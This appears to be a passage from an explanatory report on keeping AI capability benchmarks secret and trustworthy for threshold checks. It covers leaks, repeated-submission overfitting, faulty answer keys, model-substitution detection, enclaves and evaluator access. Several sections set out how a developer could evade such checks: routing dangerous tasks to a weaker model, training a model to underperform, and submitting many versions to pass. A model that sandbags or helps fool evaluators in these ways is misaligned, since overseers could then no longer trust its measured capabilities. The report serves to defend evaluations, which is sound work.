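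Under its testing policy, the ARC Prize Foundation tests a hosted model only if the developer agrees to retain none of the data. It turns down many requests, partly to limit how often it shares the tasks. It doesn't enable web search during tests, because the model could send part of a task to a search engine. The foundation also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

Hiding the tasks was still not enough. The puzzles are grids of numbers, and each number stands for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark's name nor the colours, yet the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Gemini 3 had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. The foundation believes that developers, whether on purpose or not, have trained models on huge numbers of puzzles that resemble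 the hidden ones. Starting with only the public examples, a developer can have a model invent such puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the results, and repeat this millions of times.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore designed the hidden games to be unlike the public ones. An early trial supports this approach. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports agents scoring close to the maximum on the 25 public games but draws no conclusion about the hidden ones. It also warns that a model may recognise a game from how it looks and behaves,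 even after the experimenters have removed its name.

In a threshold check, if the public samples are unlike the secret tasks, a developer can't train on imitations, but outsiders also learn less about what the test measures. A tester could partly address this by publishing retired tasks instead of special samples, though that would show developers the style of last year's tasks.

To detect leaks, the foundation watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that in 2024 the program that had won its 2020 competition scored 39 per cent on public tasks but only 17 per cent on semi-private ones. GPT-4o scored 9 and 5 per cent. If such a gap narrows over the years, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too.

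This alarm works only if the tester knows how large the gap should be for an honest model. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's documents are inconsistent even about the direction of the gap. The paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. A tester can avoid this problem by assigning tasks to the two sets at random, since an honest model should then score about the same on each. In a threshold check, the warning sign would be a lower score on the tasks the model's developer may have seen.

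### People, funders and logs

Checking tasks well requires showing them to more people. For example, ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, including the hidden ones, at a testing centre. This exposure is acceptable for puzzles but not for tasks about weapons.

A tester can limit the damage from a leak by letting each person see only a few tasks. If 60 experts write five tasks each, one disloyal expert can reveal less than 2 per cent of a 300-task suite. The engineers who run the tests are a greater risk, since they can usually see every task. The ARC Prize Foundation requires staff and board members to disclose shares, advisory roles and past or future jobs in AI companies, and to stay out of decisions about those companies. These rules do little about what an engineer remembers when he leaves for an AI company, and the only real remedy is to retire the tasks he knew.

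Funders can get a private benchmark's tasks without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on FrontierMath, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

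Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal it, and got that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's side said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. A commenter advised getting the agreement in writing.

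These statements contain no evidence that OpenAI misused its access. But the holdout set protects only against a developer that wants a high score and needs the solutions to get it, whereas a developer that wants a low score needs only the problems. A threshold check therefore requires a stricter rule, such as that of the ARC Prize Foundation, which takes donations from AI companies but gives no sponsor access to its hidden tasks.

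Testing a hosted model also puts the tasks in the developer's logs. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to several companies and wrote that they believed providers typically don't train on such data. They held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong.

Such data can be very valuable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Developers whose models take part receive many of these questions. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of data and measured how often each one won on a related test. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Most of the researchers are affiliated with Cohere, which competes on the site, so they have an interest in the result, but the experiment was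 controlled.

An agreement to retain no data reduces the risk, if the developer offers one. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring data retention for its most capable models, even for organisations that had previously arranged for zero retention. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its hidden tasks. In September, Anthropic began to withdraw the requirement after business customers complained. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes a replacement system that should eventually combine zero retention with monitoring for misuse.

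A non-profit can refuse to test a model on terms that could expose its tasks to the developer. If a government tester refuses, a possibly dangerous model goes unchecked, so the tester may have to use part of its suite and accept that those tasks may no longer be secret. A signed agreement to keep the tasks private is only a promise unless the tasks also have technical protection, because the tester can't see what happens on the developer's computers.

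### What repeated scores give away

A developer can learn about a hidden suite by submitting repeatedly and looking at the scores, even without seeing any of its tasks. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed this problem for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit lists of answers and see a score each time.

Suppose the hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an entrant knows nothing about any of them. He submits 100 lists of random answers. Each list scores close to 50 per cent, but by luck some score 51 or 52 and others 48 or 49. He reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50, so that they too have slightly more right answers than wrong ones. He then combines all 100 lists by majority vote on each question, and the combined list scores about 60 per cent. If he does the same with 400 lists, he gets about 69 per cent, though he would still score about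 50 per cent on new questions.

Four times as many submissions nearly doubled the false gain, from 10 points to 19. This fits Blum and Hardt's observation that the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

Their remedy, the Ladder, releases less information. The organiser chooses a step, say five percentage points. If a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than the step, the entrant sees the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise he sees his old score again. In the example, the first random list would show 50 per cent, and the next 99 would most likely show 50 per cent too, because a random list almost never gets above 55. The entrant therefore couldn't pick out the lucky lists to combine.

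Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. This bound rises very slowly with k, but it is weak for a small suite. With 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, it is about 17 percentage points before any constant factor. The mechanism may do much better in practice, as it did in their experiments, but the proof alone would not reassure a tester with 300 tasks. The guarantee is also weaker when an entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A tester should therefore count a company and its subsidiaries as one developer.

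In a threshold check, the developer submits models rather than lists of answers, and the simplest trick is to submit many versions and keep the one that scores lowest. Suppose a model passes if it scores below 50 per cent on a suite of 200 tasks. A model whose true ability corresponds to 52 per cent should fail, but by chance it will pass about 26 per cent of the time. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions with that same ability, the chance that at least one passes is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.74^10). This calculation assumes that the versions' scores are independent. Closely related models tend to fail the same tasks, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 26 per cent.

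Companies have done this to get high scores. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A few favoured companies could test many versions and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of hidden tasks, but choosing the best of many noisy scores works the same way there. The researchers recommend that the site permanently publish every score and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three.

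Hidden test sets can also become less reliable through ordinary use. The ARC Prize competitions used the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024 and gave entrants roughly 10,000 scores on them. The foundation thinks each score leaked a little information about the tasks, and it sees a substantial risk that entrants tuned their programs to them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), an outside review of benchmarks, reports that the benchmark's designers think it is now overfitted.

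A government tester can be much stricter than a competition. It can limit each developer to a few submissions, report only pass or fail, and keep every result on file so that a developer cannot hide the bad ones. If a model fails the check and the developer returns with a revised version, the tester should use fresh tasks from the reserve. Otherwise the developer can keep adjusting the model until it does badly on the particular tasks in the working set. Replacing tasks this way uses up the reserve quickly, so it makes sense to charge developers for repeat checks or make them wait.

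### Errors that nobody outside can find

These precautions also keep out people who might notice a mistake. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, and companies reported their scores on them for a year and a half. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after people had checked the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the 350. Only 12 of the remaining problems are public.

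In a threshold check, a wrong answer key is dangerous because it marks correct answers as failures. Suppose a fifth of the keys are wrong and the threshold is 50 per cent. A model that can solve 60 per cent of the tasks scores only 48 per cent, and the tester clears it. Neither the developer nor the tester's staff has reason to suspect a result they all hoped for.

Outsiders can look for errors in a published benchmark, though publishing doesn't prevent them. In its February audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. It then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best models' scores on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which AI agents and a researcher judged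 200 of these tasks broken, and human engineers 249. The company estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

Some hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned, so correct programs failed, while others checked too little, so incomplete programs passed. A tester can't assume that these errors cancel out, and failing correct programs is the more serious error when the verdict is "below the threshold".

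A secret suite can still have a good review, though a smaller one. Epoch AI and OpenAI both used AI models to find many of the errors by having them work through the tasks and look for inconsistencies. A tester can do this too, but it should run an open-weight model on its own isolated computers, since using a hosted model would expose the whole suite to a developer. Human experts should then solve the flagged tasks without seeing the answers. They should also check tasks that every model fails, because a broken task and a very hard one produce the same score.

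Outside reviewers are a further safeguard. The ARC Prize Foundation has a panel of three academics who review its methods and data security, but they do not review every result. Such a panel may notice a bad scoring rule but miss errors in the answer key. A few reviewers allowed to read and solve the tasks would catch more errors, but giving them access would also increase the risk of a leak.

Outsiders can check a published sample of the suite. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites the FACTS Grounding benchmark, half of whose test set is public so that outsiders can repeat part of the test. Even a smaller sample is useful if the tester draws it at random. If outsiders find faults in 10 of 50 published tasks, the error rate in the whole suite is probably between 11 and 33 per cent. A hand-picked sample would prove little, since the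 tester would tend to pick its best tasks.

Outsiders can check tasks most fully after they are retired. Once the tester publishes them, anyone can solve them, look for wrong answers, and use a fingerprint published before the test to confirm that they are the original tasks. If outsiders find serious errors, the tester can remove the faulty tasks and recalculate its old verdicts, although for an open-weight model any correction comes too late.

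## Getting access to the right model without exposing the tests or the weights

A test score applies only to the model that produced it, so the tester has to establish that the public gets that same model. The tester also has to run the benchmark without showing the developer the tasks, and usually without seeing the weights. Both are easy with an open-weight model, but with a hosted model they conflict. The surest way to identify a model is to examine its weights, but a developer that keeps its weights private makes the tester send it the tasks.

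### Open-weight models

An open-weight model has no secret weights to protect, and a tester can run it on an offline computer so that the developer never sees the tasks. If the tester includes a fingerprint of the downloaded weights in its verdict, anyone with the model can compute the fingerprint of their own copy and confirm that the verdict applies to it.

A tester that starts before the release, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, has only the developer's word that the hosted model uses the weights the developer will later publish. After the release, the tester can check this by running the downloaded weights on the same prompts and comparing the answers with those from the early test.

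The fingerprint covers one exact file, but many people will use a modified version of the model. Some users train the weights further, which can add abilities that the original did not show. Others pay a company to run the model, and that company may save money by quantising it, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits to use less memory.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 hosted versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models from nine companies. Eleven gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta published. Some differed from the original more than an entirely different model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed, but none of the companies saw the results before publication.

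A tester without enough computers of its own might rent a slightly degraded copy of the model on somebody's server, measure that weakened copy, and clear the stronger model that everybody can download. Such a copy poses little danger if the tester has cleared the original by testing it directly.

### Comparing two models by their answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A single different answer therefore proves nothing. Gao and colleagues instead compare two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from the reference weights and one from the hosted version. For every pair of answers to a prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate

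D = A(reference, reference) + A(hosted, hosted) − 2 × A(reference, hosted)

where A is the average agreement between two answers from the sources in brackets.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, while the hosted model answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise. Two reference answers agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), two hosted answers agree 52 per cent of the time, and a reference answer agrees with a hosted answer 56 per cent of the time. D is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56, or 0.08. Two copies of the same model would give zero on average.

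With few answers, D can differ from zero by chance. To allow for this, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate D, repeating this many times. If the original D is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two models probably differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting a quantised or otherwise altered model. For the commercial versions, the researchers used a stricter false-alarm limit of 1 per cent, so chance alone would explain less than one of the 11 failures. Each check cost less than a dollar.

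In one experiment, the researchers briefly trained a Llama model on programming examples and then compared it with the original on passages from Wikipedia. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through the training data. A developer that trains a model to fail hacking tasks may therefore also change how it writes about other subjects. A developer that tries to keep the other answers the same would be harder to catch, but the researchers did not study that case.

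### When there is no public copy

A hosted model usually has no public weights to compare it with. But the comparison test works on any two sources of answers, so the tester can open ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot link to the tester. The tester can then compare the answers from those accounts with the answers it received for the official test.

The tested model and the released one may differ for honest reasons. The tester often gets a version without safeguards, while customers get one that refuses dangerous requests and has extra instructions from the developer. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that tests for model substitution compare a service with one fixed configuration, so an honest change of settings looks like a substitution. A developer may also adjust a model after the test without renaming it, which *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*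 (2026) calls drift. The developer still considers it the same model, but the earlier test results may no longer apply to it.

Other methods try to recognise a model whatever its settings. One of them, LLMmap, can tell 42 versions of language models apart with over 95 per cent accuracy from their answers to eight carefully chosen prompts, according to the same paper. *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts that a model barely knows. A model may consistently give the same wrong date for an obscure event, and another model is unlikely to share many such errors. The method is meant to work even if the host changes the instructions or the randomness of the answers.

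A tester should at least avoid buying access through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied resellers that offer well-known models in countries where the developers do not sell them. Of 24 model services sold by three of these resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 per cent through the three resellers. A failed check does not prove that a reseller swapped the model, but a tester that used one of these services could declare a model below the threshold without having tested it.

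Even a government institute may not get to examine the final version of a model. When AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a way around them after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration. A tester measuring ability rather than safeguards has the same problem if the developer keeps changing the model until its release.

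### What a dishonest developer can do

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well these methods work against a company that expects them. It mostly considers a company that sells a cheap model under the name of an expensive one. The company sends any test question it recognises to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

In a threshold check, the developer would do the reverse. It would send the hacking tasks to a weak model and every other prompt, including the tester's identity checks, to the real one. It would not have to send every hacking task to the weak model. Suppose the real model solves 60 per cent of the tasks, the weak one solves 20 per cent, and a model must score below 50 per cent to pass. Sending slightly more than a quarter of the tasks to the weak model is enough to pass on average.

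A small share of substituted answers is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues applied the test by Gao and colleagues to a mix of answers from a full model and its quantised version. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, the test did no better than chance. A much weaker model would be easier to detect, but the tester would still have to look for it among the answers to the dangerous tasks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns against specially constructed prompts because a dishonest company can spot and reroute them.

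The developer could help by reporting the probability the model calculates for each possible token before picking one. These probabilities depend closely on the weights, and Cai and colleagues consider them the best evidence available without special hardware. But they also vary slightly between machines and software, and the tester needs its own copy of the model to know which probabilities to expect. The developer can also stop reporting them. The researchers conclude that no method based on software alone is reliable against a determined developer. Comparing answers is still worth doing every time, because it takes little effort and can expose careless mistakes and clumsy cheating.

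### Promises, visits and neutral rooms

The weakest arrangement for testing a hosted model is a contract in which the developer promises not to log the tasks. It needs no new equipment and works with a model of any size, but the tester can't check whether the developer kept the promise or which model answered. The contract's main value is to give the tester a claim for breach if a company name invented for one of the tasks later appears in a model's answers.

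A tester working on the developer's premises can learn more, and the weights never have to leave the building. The tester can watch the staff copy the weights to an isolated machine and compute the fingerprint there, then later compare it with the fingerprint of the version that customers use. At the end, the tester can have the machine's storage erased while it watches. But the developer supplied the machine and could have built in a way to record the tasks. The people involved will also remember secrets after they leave. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, companies have discussed measures with evaluators that include having an employee watch visiting evaluators as they work and barring those evaluators from working at a rival at the same time.

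In a neutral facility, a third party owns and operates the computers. The developer brings its weights and the tester brings its tasks, both on encrypted disks. Engineers from both sides inspect the machine together, load the disks, and run the suite with no connection to the outside. Only the score leaves the room, and the operator then destroys the storage. Neither side controls the machine, but both have to trust the operator. Many developers would hesitate to let their weights leave the building, because they could be stolen. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk.

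### One test inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware replaces some of the trust in people with trust in a chip. Some processors can set aside a sealed part of the computer, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to see or change what happens inside. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software is loaded in the enclave. The signing key is stored in the chip, and nobody is supposed to be able to extract it.

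Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a benchmark test around such an enclave and built a prototype. It works as follows.

1. The tester and a regulator agree on the tasks and the marking software.
2. The enclave starts from a software image that anyone can inspect. It generates two matching keys: a public one that locks data and a private one, kept inside the enclave, that unlocks it.
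3. The chip signs an attestation containing the fingerprint of the loaded software and the public key. The developer and the tester both check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published image.
4. The developer uses the public key to encrypt its weights, and the tester does the same with its tasks and marking software. Both send the encrypted files to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the files and computes their fingerprints. It runs the test in a closed-off compartment so that neither the model nor the marking software can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
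6. One overall score comes out. The chip signs a second attestation that ties this score to the fingerprints of the model, the tasks and the marking software, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The design hides the weights from the tester and the tasks from the developer. The log shows which file got which score, but customers may be using a different file. To address this, the developer also runs its public service in an enclave, which checks the fingerprint of the weights against the log and does not start if they differ. Each customer can then get a signed statement with every answer. If the developer uses enclaves only for the test, the tester has to rely on comparing answers, which is a weaker method.

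Releasing only one score protects both sides but makes mistakes harder to find. If a model fails a task because a tool is missing, the tester can't tell without the full record of the attempt. The enclave could encrypt that record and send it to the tester. The developer would then need to be sure that the tester's software could not copy the weights into the record, so the software should be able to query the model but not read its weights file. In hacking tests, the simulated network also has to run inside protected machines. Otherwise, whoever owns the computers could watch the attack and learn the task.

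### What trusted hardware costs and how it can fail

The prototype ran a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, because the enclaves the researchers used could not include graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which large models normally run. It produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. At that speed, the 100 million tokens that Kimi K3's testers allowed per attempt would take more than 600 days.

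Schnabl and colleagues also had to quantise the model to fit it into the enclave. The quantised model answered 51.4 per cent of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version on the GPU. They attribute the gap to the reduced precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in. This would be a serious flaw in a threshold check, because the tester would be measuring a weaker model than the one on sale.

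Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which are much faster. Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size on one Nvidia H100 GPU and lost less than 3 per cent of its speed when it handled 64 requests at once. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger slowdown on the same type of GPU. The two models they tested produced 17.7 and 21.1 per cent more tokens per second without the protection.

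Large models need several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 3 per cent slower with protection on all eight. Badly configured software increased the slowdown to between 30 and 40 per cent, which may explain part of the disagreement between earlier measurements. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower with protection, which matters if the tester wants to train the model further as part of the test. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they tested only one machine. A model that needs several machines would have to send encrypted data between them, which they expect to be harder.

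Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least for models that fit on one such machine. But these results don't show that the protection holds. Asad and Grunseid assumed that it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, one of the usual security features, turned off.

Schnabl and colleagues mention several known kinds of attack on enclaves. In a side-channel attack, an attacker deduces secrets from outward signs, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. In memory aliasing, an attacker tricks the processor into treating two addresses as the same piece of memory. Manufacturers fix such flaws when researchers report them. Because the attestation names the software version, both sides can refuse to use a version with a known flaw, but this doesn't protect them against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

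Someone who has the machine in their own building for months has far more opportunity to attack it than a remote hacker, so it would make sense to combine trusted hardware with a neutral facility. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is awkward if they are rival states and the manufacturer is based in one of them. They could repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers, so that a false score would go unnoticed only if every chip produced it. But each extra chip is another place from which the weights or the tasks could leak.

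### Proofs and joint computation

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its weights. It then runs the model and attaches to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights. But the developer still has to see the tasks to run the model on them.

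To hide the tasks as well, the two sides need to compute the answer jointly. One way is to use encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose the tester's input is the numbers 3 and 5, and the developer's weights are 2 and 4. The tester encrypts the 3 and the 5 and sends them to the developer. Without decrypting anything, the developer multiplies them by 2 and 4, adds the products, and sends back the encrypted sum, which the tester decrypts to get 26. The developer has not learned the input, and the tester cannot work out both weights from a single result. The tester usually could with a second result, so a real system also has to hide the intermediate steps.

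Joint computation does not prove that the developer used the right weights, so it would need to be combined with a proof of that, and both techniques are slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Faster systems have appeared since, but Schnabl and colleagues describe the proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their approach, which was about a hundred times slower than a GPU. A tester might use a proof to spot-check a few answers from a small model, but a hacking test with millions of tokens is not feasible for now.

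| Arrangement | Who sees the tasks | Who sees the weights | What both sides must trust | Works for the largest models today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, run offline | Tester | Everyone | Nothing beyond the tester's own security | Yes, if the tester has enough computers |
| No-logging contract | Tester and developer | Developer | The developer's promise | Yes |
| Tester on the developer's premises | Tester, and the developer if it records them | Developer, and the tester if allowed | The developer's machine and the visitors' discretion | Yes |
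| Neutral facility | Tester, and the operator if dishonest | Developer, and the operator if dishonest | The operator | Technically yes, if developers let the weights travel |
| Trusted hardware | Tester | Developer | The chip's manufacturer and the absence of unknown flaws | Partly: measured on one machine with eight GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Tester and developer | Developer | The mathematics and the software | No |
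| Joint computation with proof | Tester | Developer | The mathematics and the software | No |

For a hosted model, the most practical choice today is probably to run the tests on an isolated machine on the developer's premises or in a neutral facility, using trusted hardware if the model fits on it. All of these options need the developer's cooperation, and a tester with no legal right to access has to negotiate for it.

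### Who can demand access

The European Union has given the European Commission such a right. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check that the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate serious risks that could affect the whole Union. It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it may demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

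Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice accompanying the Act agree to give evaluators adequate access. How much access is adequate depends on the test, and deeper access means the developer exposes more. A written chemistry exam needs only an interface that returns answers. For a hacking test, the tester also needs a version of the model that does not refuse. To find out what users could get from a model by training it further, the tester must be able to train it, either directly or through a service that the developer runs.

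A legal right to access does not solve the practical problems. To get around them, the Commission would have to use its power to ask for access through technical means other than the developer's interface, such as an isolated machine or an enclave.

Elsewhere, access mostly depends on what developers offer. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic first chose Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

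On October 15, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain confidential details. METR has the highest level, with similar publication rights. SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test, has the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

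METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that the design could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six METR evaluators also keep their work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with an agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods among its rules. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may see source code, training data and versions of models saved at different stages of training, depending on the assessment.

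Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

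Most of this work concerns whether models behave as their developers intend, and only SecureBio's review comes close to a threshold check. But an embedded tester with the same access could help with such a check by computing the fingerprint of the weights used in a secret test and comparing it with that of the weights serving customers. The tester would not need to see the model's design, and the fingerprint reveals nothing about it.

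## Drawing out what the model can do

A tester can have the right model on a secure machine and still underestimate its capabilities. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name three difficulties for countries that want to evaluate each other's models: getting the correct model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective. They warn that the third may remain even after the first two are solved.

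A score shows what a model did with the tester's prompts, tools and budget. Someone with more patience or money may get more out of the same model, so a verdict of "below the threshold" covers only people who make no more effort than the tester did. If the threshold is there to stop a well-funded criminal group, the tester has to work about as hard as that group would. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's report on practice among large AI companies, applies the same standard.

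### Prompts and tools

The easiest improvement is a better prompt. A model that can do a task may still fail if the instructions are unclear. The Frontier Model Forum recommends wording the same request in several ways and consulting the people who trained the model. Testers with a secret benchmark can ask those people only for general advice, because they can't show them the tasks.

The harness can matter far more. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

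| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

If this were a threshold check with a pass mark of 80 per cent, Astra would pass at every level of effort with one harness and fail at every level with the other. The higher scores also cost less to obtain, so a tester can't assume that a more expensive test is more thorough.

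OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but anyone using its interface can turn on the same two settings.

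In a threshold check, the developer has no reason to point out such a problem. The tester should therefore begin with the settings that the developer uses in its own products, since attackers will have them too. If the test runs on an isolated machine, the developer has to supply the weights along with the software for any features, such as compaction, that are part of its online service.

Harnesses also complicate comparisons between models. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the older model's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. A tester whose pass mark is an earlier model's score could make the same mistake by giving the new model a poorer harness than the old one had.

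### Number of attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If a model completes a task in 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^20). Whether the tester should allow 20 attempts depends on how much a failure would hurt the attacker's chances. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on his own computer can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, but on a live network each failure may alert the defenders.

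It also matters whether the attacker can tell that an attempt has worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly. In one condition they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other they confirmed only that it was saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

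Hackers can usually tell immediately whether they have broken into a system, so a hacking test should also let the model see whether its attempts succeed. But novices in a laboratory may need weeks to discover that the model's advice was wrong. A biology test that gives the model credit if any one of its ten answers is correct would therefore overstate how much it helps them, unless they have some way to pick the correct answer.

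### Token and time budgets

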